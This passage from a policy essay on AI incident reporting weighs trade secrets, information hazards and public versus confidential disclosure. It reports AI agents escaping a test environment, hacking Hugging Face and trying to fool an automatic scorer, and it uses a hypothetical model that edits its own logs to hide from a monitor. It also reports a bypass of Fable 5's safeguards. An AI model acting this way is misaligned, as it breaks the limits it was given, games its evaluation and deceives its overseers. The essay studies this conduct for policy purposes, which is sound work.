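Morten accepts that some corporate secrets deserve protection but thinks agencies greatly overestimate their legal duty to protect them. Most major federal regulators, including the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), may lawfully publish at least some genuine trade secrets. Congress has prohibited some agencies, notably the Federal Trade Commission, from doing so. For the others, the Fifth Amendment can make publication expensive but not illegal.

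In his examples, what the company kept secret was also what made its product dangerous. In 1941, FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. The company had put the tablet machines for two drugs side by side, where workers could easily mix the drugs up. Winthrop kept its manufacturing process secret, but the FDA published the relevant details and then drew on what had gone wrong to write the first manufacturing controls for the whole industry. In 2016, the blood-testing company Theranos invoked trade secrets to try to stop health officials from releasing an inspection report on its laboratory. After the officials released it, outside experts judged the company's device unreliable, and Theranos cancelled or corrected tens of thousands of results.

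Morten proposes a bounded "garden" of information. An agency would give access to some users, such as academic researchers, on terms that forbid commercial use, and would keep competitors out. If that works, the trade secret argument supports excluding competitors but not the public as a whole. The agency would have to vet users and enforce the terms, and a leak would still destroy the secret.

Companies have an incentive to label embarrassing facts as trade secrets. Amy Kapczynski's *The Public History of Trade Secrets* argues that courts have abandoned so many of the old limits that a company can now claim almost any confidential information as a trade secret. The best recent test of such claims comes from car crash reporting. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance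 systems. It publishes the reports but lets companies ask it to withhold a few fields, including the crash narrative.

Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every crash narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Waymo, Zoox and the others published detailed accounts. Tesla's lawyers argued in court that rivals could use crash data to "assess the efficacy" of Tesla's hardware and software, The Drive reported. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 narratives from its robotaxi service in Austin, so the lawyers' claim could be checked against them.

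Most of the narratives are mundane. Thirteen of the crashes caused only property damage, and in several a human driver ran into the back of a stationary Tesla. In two crashes, a remote operator took over after the software got stuck, then drove the car into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that remote staff at other services usually advise the driving software and don't drive. None of the narratives explains how the software works, but they do describe cars hitting a chain, a trailer hitch and a pole. A rival could infer that the system has trouble with small obstacles, so Tesla's argument had some merit, but passengers and regulators would want to know the same thing.

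*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for similar data about Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and in spring 2026 a federal judge ruled mostly for the company. Crash narratives and version numbers were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The agency failed to show that harm would follow from releasing data on the vehicles' operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work). So "overclaiming" is the wrong word if it means claiming more confidentiality than the law allows. The crash reports are better evidence that the law lets companies withhold facts of considerable value to the public even when their value to competitors is modest.

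Some confidentiality claims go further. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter to NHTSA during an audit, asks for secrecy "in perpetuity" for all the material it marks, partly because "nefarious actors" might use the material to smear the brand. The *Monsanto* footnote distinguishes this kind of bad publicity from the loss of a trade secret.

Tesla has not released its driver-assistance narratives in the same way. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the redacted filings one by one to accidents in the news. The matches show that the redactions hide the cause of a crash but often fail to hide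 which crash it was.

### Findings that help attackers

The argument about attackers would apply equally to a charity that built frontier models, because it doesn't depend on whether the developer profits from secrecy. Bostrom's paper on information hazards distinguishes several kinds, three of which matter most here. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information already available, and so shows an attacker which of many known possibilities is worth pursuing.

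The log-tampering report could contain all three. The exact commands are data. The idea is that a model can hide its actions from a monitor that relies on logs the model can edit. Anyone in computer security could have thought of that, but the report would draw attention to it by confirming that it worked at a leading company.

Redaction works well for data hazards but poorly for the other kinds. The company can delete the commands, but it can hardly describe the incident without conveying the idea. But if officials treated every attention hazard as a reason for secrecy, they could withhold almost any incident report, because each one shows that something can go wrong. They need a way to weigh how much a report helps attackers against how much it helps everyone else.

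In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from publication if they would have found the information anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if the information leads them to look for a fix, an effective fix exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Computer security specialists often publish software flaws because these conditions tend to favour defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers could not assume the same balance in their field.

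Suppose 20 developers use monitors with the same weakness. An attacker needs three days to exploit a published description of it, and each developer needs ten days to repair its monitor. If the first company publishes everything at once, each of the 20 is exposed for seven days, or 140 developer-days. If it warns the others privately and publishes 30 days later, perhaps 18 will have made the repair. The other two start their repairs when the description is published and are exposed for seven days each, so the total falls to 14. If nobody ever publishes, the total could be zero, but those two may never fix the flaw and would remain vulnerable to anyone who discovers it independently. For a flaw like this, the risk that publication will help attackers supports a delay but not permanent secrecy.

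Unlike a software flaw, a dangerous biological method can't be fixed with a patch. Suppose a company's tests show that its model can describe a workable way to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. A vaccine might take months or years to develop and distribute, and there may never be one. Publishing the method would put people at risk immediately, and perhaps indefinitely, so waiting 30 days would achieve very little. The company should tell officials and a few others who can reduce the risk, such as firms that make DNA to order, and keep the method itself out of every public document.

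Methods of getting past a model's refusals fall between these cases. A developer can block a particular method within days if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Kolt and colleagues recognise that attackers could intercept reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. However, they decide who receives information based more on its commercial sensitivity than on its danger. In their biosecurity examples, developers give a list of the biology data used in training only to the government, but share evidence that a model can help someone synthesise a controlled pathogen with the government, outside experts and competing developers. Someone worried mainly about attackers might do nearly the reverse. The proposal partly addresses this concern by requiring the experts to maintain strong security and by letting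 developers send the most dangerous findings to only some government bodies.

### What a state can do with a warning

Unlike a journalist, a government that learns of a flaw in hospital software can get the hospitals to repair it. Executive Order 14409 tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would confirm that reported vulnerabilities are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate patch distribution, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also tells the federal cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. Security officials want developers to warn them early, under nondisclosure terms that protect the companies' intellectual property.

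Officials may also understand a warning better than most readers would. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't create justified trust in frontier developers, because many details are "legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation". They propose publishing summaries or redacted versions of audit reports and giving the full reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Intelligence agencies can compare a report with what they know about hostile groups. Bommasani and colleagues note that other regulators may already have the power to deal with a problem that a report reveals. A report can therefore be useful even where no AI law provides a remedy.

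The case for confidential reporting depends on who receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs the ability to keep information secure, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They describe this combination as a new capacity that governments will have to develop. A state emergency agency with no power over developers has only part of it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on governments alone for technical expertise, which is one reason they want private auditors.

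The clearinghouse works well for a flaw in widely used software, where officials know who needs the patch. If a developer reports that its model edited its own logs, officials would first have to decide what the state should do. They might warn other developers, test the model themselves or demand changes. The case for giving an agency exclusive access to the information is weaker if it can do none of these.

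### The chemical plant reading rooms

Since 2000, American chemical safety law has contained a compromise between publication and confidential reporting. A rule that grew out of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act requires facilities holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the EPA. About 15,000 facilities filed the first plans, most of them in 1999. Each plan includes a worst-case scenario that estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance.

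The EPA had planned to put everything online. Neighbours could see what threatened them, and companies might reduce their stocks of chemicals to avoid an alarming figure. The FBI objected that terrorists could use a searchable national database to choose targets, ranking every plant in the country by how many people an attack might kill. Congress suspended public access to the scenarios in August 1999 while the government weighed the risks and benefits.

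A year later, the EPA and the Justice Department issued a joint rule that moved the worst-case scenarios to at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors must show identification. They can read paper copies and take notes, but can't photocopy or remove anything. Each month, they can read the scenarios for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country, plus those for facilities near their home or workplace. At ten a month, reading the scenarios for all 15,000 facilities would take 125 years.

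The arrangement restricts bulk searching but does not change the content of each scenario, so a family living beside a chlorine tank can read the same estimate as an official. However, the limit of ten also hinders people with good reasons to compare plants across the country, such as a journalist investigating which companies store the most chlorine near schools.

Frontier AI companies are too few for such a quota to protect much. If five developers file three incident reports between them, a visitor can read them all in an afternoon. A chemical plant's scenario is most useful to an attacker when compared with thousands of others, but a few lines of commands from a single AI report may be enough, and a visitor could copy those into a notebook. A reading room would work better for a developer's long assessment of the risks of in-house use. A rival would gain most from studying and combining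 many of its details, which is difficult by hand, while a researcher could still check whether the reasoning makes sense.

The decision to split the document is the more useful precedent. The reading-room rule covers only the parts of each risk management plan that raised a specific fear, and most of each plan was never subject to it.

### Which parts of a report have a claim to secrecy

An AI incident report can be split in the same way. The table rates how strongly each of the two arguments for withholding applies to the usual contents of a report, using the log-tampering case as an example.

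| Content | In the log-tampering case | Claim as a trade secret | Claim as an information hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Two consecutive nights | None | None, once the flaw is fixed |
| Type of failure | The model deceived its developer to evade monitoring | Very weak | Weak; mainly an attention hazard |
| Harm | Several unmonitored jobs, nobody hurt | Very weak | Weak |
| Safeguard that failed | The monitor relied on logs the model could edit | Moderate, if the design is unusual | Strong until other developers have fixed theirs, then weak |
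| Model details | Name, architecture, training data, computing power | Weak for the name, strong for the rest | Usually weak |
| Method | The exact commands | Moderate at most | Strong for as long as there is no defence |

Model details have the strongest claim to trade secret protection, and readers rarely need them to understand what went wrong. Kolt and colleagues propose that incident reports describe the hazardous use without revealing the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. Congress made a similar distinction for pesticides in 1978, when it opened test results to the public but continued to protect manufacturing processes. It also let the EPA reveal protected details about certain ingredients if people's health required it. An AI law could include the same exception, for example where a flaw in training data affects every model trained on it.

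It is harder to decide whether the model's name should be confidential. Competitors would learn little from it that they couldn't find on the company's website, unless the model is unreleased. Users need the name to know whether they are affected. But the judge in the *Washington Post* case accepted that Tesla's version numbers were confidential, since a rival could combine them with crash data to track how well each version performed. A frontier developer could make the same argument about model names in a series of incident reports.

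The case for keeping the failed safeguard and the method confidential weakens once other developers have fixed the flaw. A law could require the company or the agency to publish both at that point, except for methods that have no defence. SB 53's exemption has no time limit, so it protects a flaw that everyone fixed years ago as fully as one that remains unfixed.

Apart from the company's description, there is little reason to keep the information on California's four-item form secret, but the exemption covers the whole filing. The need to protect trade secrets or keep information from attackers can't justify withholding a plain statement that a named company's model deceived the company in March. The company would certainly prefer to avoid the embarrassment, but sparing it serves the public only if companies would otherwise report less.

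## The case for publishing to everyone

Bommasani and colleagues often put the public first because citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups tend to find a technology's harms early, often before officials, while governments have limited resources for looking. California's legislature accepted only part of that reasoning. In its findings for SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it called for reporting that informs both "the government and the public", but its finding about critical safety incidents mentions only the government as the recipient.

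In October 2024, soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed a set of transparency rules in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Developers would announce major new capabilities in models still under development, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, publish their safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), and protect whistleblowers. The announcement rule would apply before deployment, unlike SB 53's transparency reports. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI. Ball was a policy analyst who later advised on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the California report, and has since joined OpenAI.

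Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more to governments and governments to protect trade secrets, but they also want officials to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies. *Total research transparency would be nice* comes closer to a case for publishing everything. Its author, who had just led a long effort to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, complains that outside evaluators must justify in advance any information they want to share. Under near-total openness, the company would instead have to justify withholding it.

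### What the public adds

Part of the argument from outside expertise is that many readers can be more likely to catch a flaw than a few reviewers, even if each reader is less likely to notice it. Suppose Cal OES has five reviewers, and each has a 10% chance of noticing that the company's repair in the log-tampering case leaves a second way to blind the monitor. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 41%. If 500 outsiders read the same report independently and each has only a 1% chance, the chance is above 99%.

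That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the outsiders don't all make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside evaluators are more numerous, more independent and more diverse in background than a company's own staff. The second is that the public version contains the relevant detail. If the company cuts its description of the repair, the 500 outsiders have no chance of finding the flaw, while the five officials with the full file still have a 41% chance. Outside expertise is therefore a good reason to publish what happened and how the company responded, but a weaker reason to publish a redacted summary instead of showing someone the full report.

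A published warning also reaches developers, customers and potential victims without anyone having to draw up a list of recipients. Bommasani and colleagues note that different developers' models often share the same weakness, so a method of getting past one model's refusals may work on many others. An agency could pass a warning on, but it would first have to work out who needs it. In the log-tampering case, each developer knows whether its own monitor relies on logs that a model can edit, but Cal OES probably doesn't know which developers' monitors do.

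Publication also lets outsiders check both the company and the state. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's published framework promised special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had released such a model without some of them. Whether or not the accusation is right, the group could make it only because the framework was public. The public framework also lets anyone who finds the accusation convincing ask why the attorney general has or hasn't acted.

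Voters also need facts to judge policy. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 and called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Voters had few real incidents to help them judge whether that was right. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. If that evidence goes only to officials, voters have to take the officials' word for what it shows or wait for an anonymized yearly summary.

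The California report's best-known historical examples support publication less directly than they seem to. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative. These companies kept their findings from regulators as well as the public, so a confidential report to the government would have solved part of the problem. Publication would also have let smokers act on the research without waiting for a regulator.

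In the United States, a law that requires a company to publish information can be challenged as compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold such a law under the First Amendment if the required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. A duty to publish that a model altered its developer's logs on two nights in March would probably be upheld, while a duty to publish an opinion on how close this came to catastrophe would be easier to challenge.

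### The Hugging Face break-in

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026, some of its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Information about the break-in came out through several channels, which makes it the best recent case for comparing those channels.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
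|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents escape their test environment and attack Hugging Face, which detects and contains the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, without knowing whose model was responsible, and says it has told law enforcement | Everyone |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data | Hugging Face |
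| 19 and 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its role | Everyone |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services | Everyone |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 | Legislators and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports | Everyone |

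Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was useful before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Other platforms could learn that the attacker had entered through a weakness, already fixed, in the software that processes uploaded datasets. The company also warned defenders that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had used a freely downloadable model instead and advised others to have one ready.

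The notice also reached OpenAI, the company responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still unaware of its part in the attack when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. When OpenAI found its own agents' activity two days later, it already knew that an unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face. The notice probably made it easier for OpenAI to connect that activity to the attack, although OpenAI hasn't said so.

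Had SB 53 applied, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to report, 15 days after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role after two days, in far more detail than the four items on California's form. It said that it had lowered the models' usual refusals for the test, and that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It reported the flaw privately to the software's maker and said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. Advocates of publication often cite this case, but some of its most urgent warnings were private.

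The public post reached a wider audience. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, passed on OpenAI's additional details in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). A California State Assembly committee cited the post in its background paper for a hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity. Arnold and Llerena found outside experts "invaluable" in analysing the event and noted that most of them worked outside government. Some of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look harder or speak sooner, but doesn't prove it.

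### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also gave three outsiders access to records it didn't publish. Two worked at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the assessment. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Because there were too many to read by hand, they relied heavily on one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack to sort through them.

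The investigation changed the public account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that they did it to get the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. No number of readers could have established this from OpenAI's first post, because the evidence was in the transcripts. The correction therefore supports giving a few outsiders deep access and publishing their findings more than it supports publishing a company's own summary.

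The access came with agreed limits. The investigators could answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how well OpenAI had investigated it or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe it. They stated that it hadn't, except where the report said so.

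By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report of its own, and the investigators' report ran to 91 pages. Several important matters were still unknown to the public, or rested only on OpenAI's word:

- **The exact instructions.** Forlini found that OpenAI had left out the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. The investigators described the instructions only in general terms.
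- **The missed warning.** OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about this, or didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI was still reviewing why.
- **The main model.** OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used this model, to protect its intellectual property.
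- **The later intrusion.** Between 13 and 19 July the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had agreed to leave this out, so the public has only OpenAI's account.
- **What the authorities knew.** Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement, and OpenAI said it had been in touch with the authorities too, but neither published what it told them. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, a forum post, claims that OpenAI learned of the attack from an FBI call on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own security alert, and nothing public confirms the claim about the FBI.
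- **Other incidents.** As KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out, nobody in government could say how often this had happened at companies that chose not to mention it.

If the FBI call happened, a confidential report from Hugging Face to the police may have done more than any publication to stop the agents, which were still active inside OpenAI's systems. The current evidence isn't good enough to credit either channel.

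### Why the legal channel was silent

Cal OES contributed almost nothing to what the public learned, but this doesn't show that confidential reporting fails. On the office's reading, no report was required because the event fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If the law had required developers to publish these incidents instead of reporting them to the state, OpenAI would not have had to publish anything either.

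Officials could also have used a better confidential channel to get information missing from the public disclosure. If the definition had covered the break-in and officials had been able to ask follow-up questions, they might have demanded the prompt, the records from late May and an outside assessment of OpenAI's repairs. Nobody could make OpenAI tell its readers more than it chose to. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet, so relying on voluntary disclosure penalises the more open companies.

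Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Mission Local reported that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which the company's agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not previously disclosed it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI might have published anyway, but we can't tell from this case how companies behave when nobody else knows about an incident.

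Still, the published facts let people judge the state as well as the company. Outsiders knew roughly what had happened, so they could debate whether Cal OES had applied the law correctly. They couldn't have done so if OpenAI had filed a confidential report and the office had privately decided that it didn't qualify. Within weeks, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. On 18 November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state recommended wider incident reporting and cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments. A wider definition would bring more incidents to Cal OES, but the public still couldn't request the reports unless the legislature also changed the records exemption.

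### Whether publication changes conduct

The Hugging Face case shows how publication spreads information, but one event can't show whether publication makes companies safer. The best-known evidence comes from pollution reporting. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures for every plant. Anyone can search and copy these figures, unlike the worst-case scenarios in the federal reading rooms.

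James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) studied the EPA's release of the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton compared the share prices of 436 publicly traded companies that day with the prices that general market movements would have predicted. On average, the companies lost $4.1 million more in value than the market explained. The fall suggests that the figures, which the companies already knew, were news to investors. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

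In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen examined whether companies that lost share value then cut their pollution. They compared the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most when their emissions became public with others in the same industries. The 40 later reduced their emissions more than their peers did, as one would expect if managers responded to investors' reactions. This is the most direct evidence in either study that publication changes conduct.

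A fall in reported releases may not be a real reduction, because manufacturers can estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a company can lower its figure by changing its method. Some real reductions might also have happened without publicity. Suppose a plant normally releases 60 tons of a chemical but reports 100 after a bad year. If investors sell its shares and its releases return to 60 the next year, the drop looks like a response to publicity, but the plant has only gone back to normal. Total reported releases fell by nearly half over the inventory's first decade or so, but Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary reduction programme in the same years.

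The main limitation of Konar and Cohen's study for choosing between publishing and reporting in confidence is that every company in it had its emissions published. The study can show that companies with larger share price falls made larger emissions cuts, but not whether the cuts would have been smaller or larger if only the EPA had seen the figures.

The mechanism may also work less well for frontier AI. Investors could compare hundreds of manufacturers each year because they all reported pounds of the same chemicals. California's incident reports are rare, short and hard to compare, and a company that monitors its models closely may report more incidents than a careless one. If California published the reports by company, investors might penalize the company that monitors more closely. A fairer measure would need to adjust for how much each company uses its models and apply the same standard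 of detection to all of them. For example, an outside auditor could count how many times agents got around their controls per million hours of in-house use.

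## The objection that confidential access gives the state leverage over companies

Some critics object that each confidential report of a weakness adds to the state's leverage over a company. Only officials see such a report, whereas investors, journalists and rivals could also read a published one. But officials have powers over the company that these other groups lack, such as cancelling its contracts, blocking its exports or investigating it.

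### How a report could become leverage

Suppose the company in the log-tampering case has told only Cal OES that its model blinded its monitor. The objection has four steps:

1. An official learns of a weakness that the public doesn't know about. Here the official is a governor's aide.
2. The official's government has tools it can use largely at its own discretion. The state could let a contract lapse or open an investigation, and someone could leak the report. A federal official might also be able to restrict exports.
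3. The company can't easily complain in public, because it would have to explain that its own model deceived it.
4. The company does what the aide wants, although no law requires it. In this case, it drops a lawsuit against the state.

The aide could pressure the company without threatening it, perhaps just by mentioning the report and the lawsuit in the same conversation. Even a small risk of losing a contract can persuade a company to drop a lawsuit. Suppose dropping it would cost the company $10 million, and the company sees a 10% chance that refusing would lose it a $200 million contract. Refusing then has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company gives in. If the incident were already public, the company could complain openly and officials would have to explain why they were ending the contract. If that cut the chance to 3%, the expected cost would be $6 million and the company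 would continue the lawsuit.

When a company publishes its safety information, officials therefore have nothing to leak, and the company has much less to hide. But the government can still use its contracts and export powers to pressure the company, and a public scandal may give it a better excuse to do so.

A use limit is a rule that officials may use a report only for stated purposes. Under such a limit, the aide would still know about the tampering but could not lawfully base a contract decision on it. The rule is hard to enforce when nobody can prove why a contract ended.

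The strongest protection is to require a court's approval before the government acts. Officials would have to justify the action to a judge on lawful grounds, and the company could respond, under seal if the details were sensitive.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-documented test of this mechanism is the 2026 conflict between Anthropic and the US government, which began as a contract dispute with the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history.

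American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

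Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that no American company had received this designation before.

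The government argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions and might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael later said that Anthropic had told the department in December to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander could reasonably worry about depending on that call, even if Anthropic always acted in good faith. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that didn't trust the model could stop buying it.

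Two courts have reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems.

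Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review that designation. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech claim.

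The judges disagreed over whether the law covers only hostile acts such as sabotage. The majority held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. CCIA warns that the ruling could let the government use the law to coerce contractors. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law doesn't reach a contractor who openly enforces agreed restrictions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

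In this dispute, the government had a powerful discretionary tool and made an explicit threat, but the dispute didn't depend on a secret. Anthropic appealed to the public and, if Judge Lin is right, the government punished it for doing so. Being free to complain publicly is therefore weaker protection than the four steps suggest. That freedom helped Anthropic mainly in court, where its public statements were the basis of the free speech claim that Lin accepted.

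### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was cooperating with other parts of the government during the same months. In April it announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It briefed senior officials first, then gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. Herrera and Nolan reported that officials later approved a list of 111 more organisations that Anthropic had given them, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before the company's next launch.

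On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others helped test those safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Only the week before, the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

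Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

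The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and said only that there was a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

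Anthropic said that night that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. By its account, the method had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

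David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's side the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails that separated a consumer product from Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when he refused, they issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes, and pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

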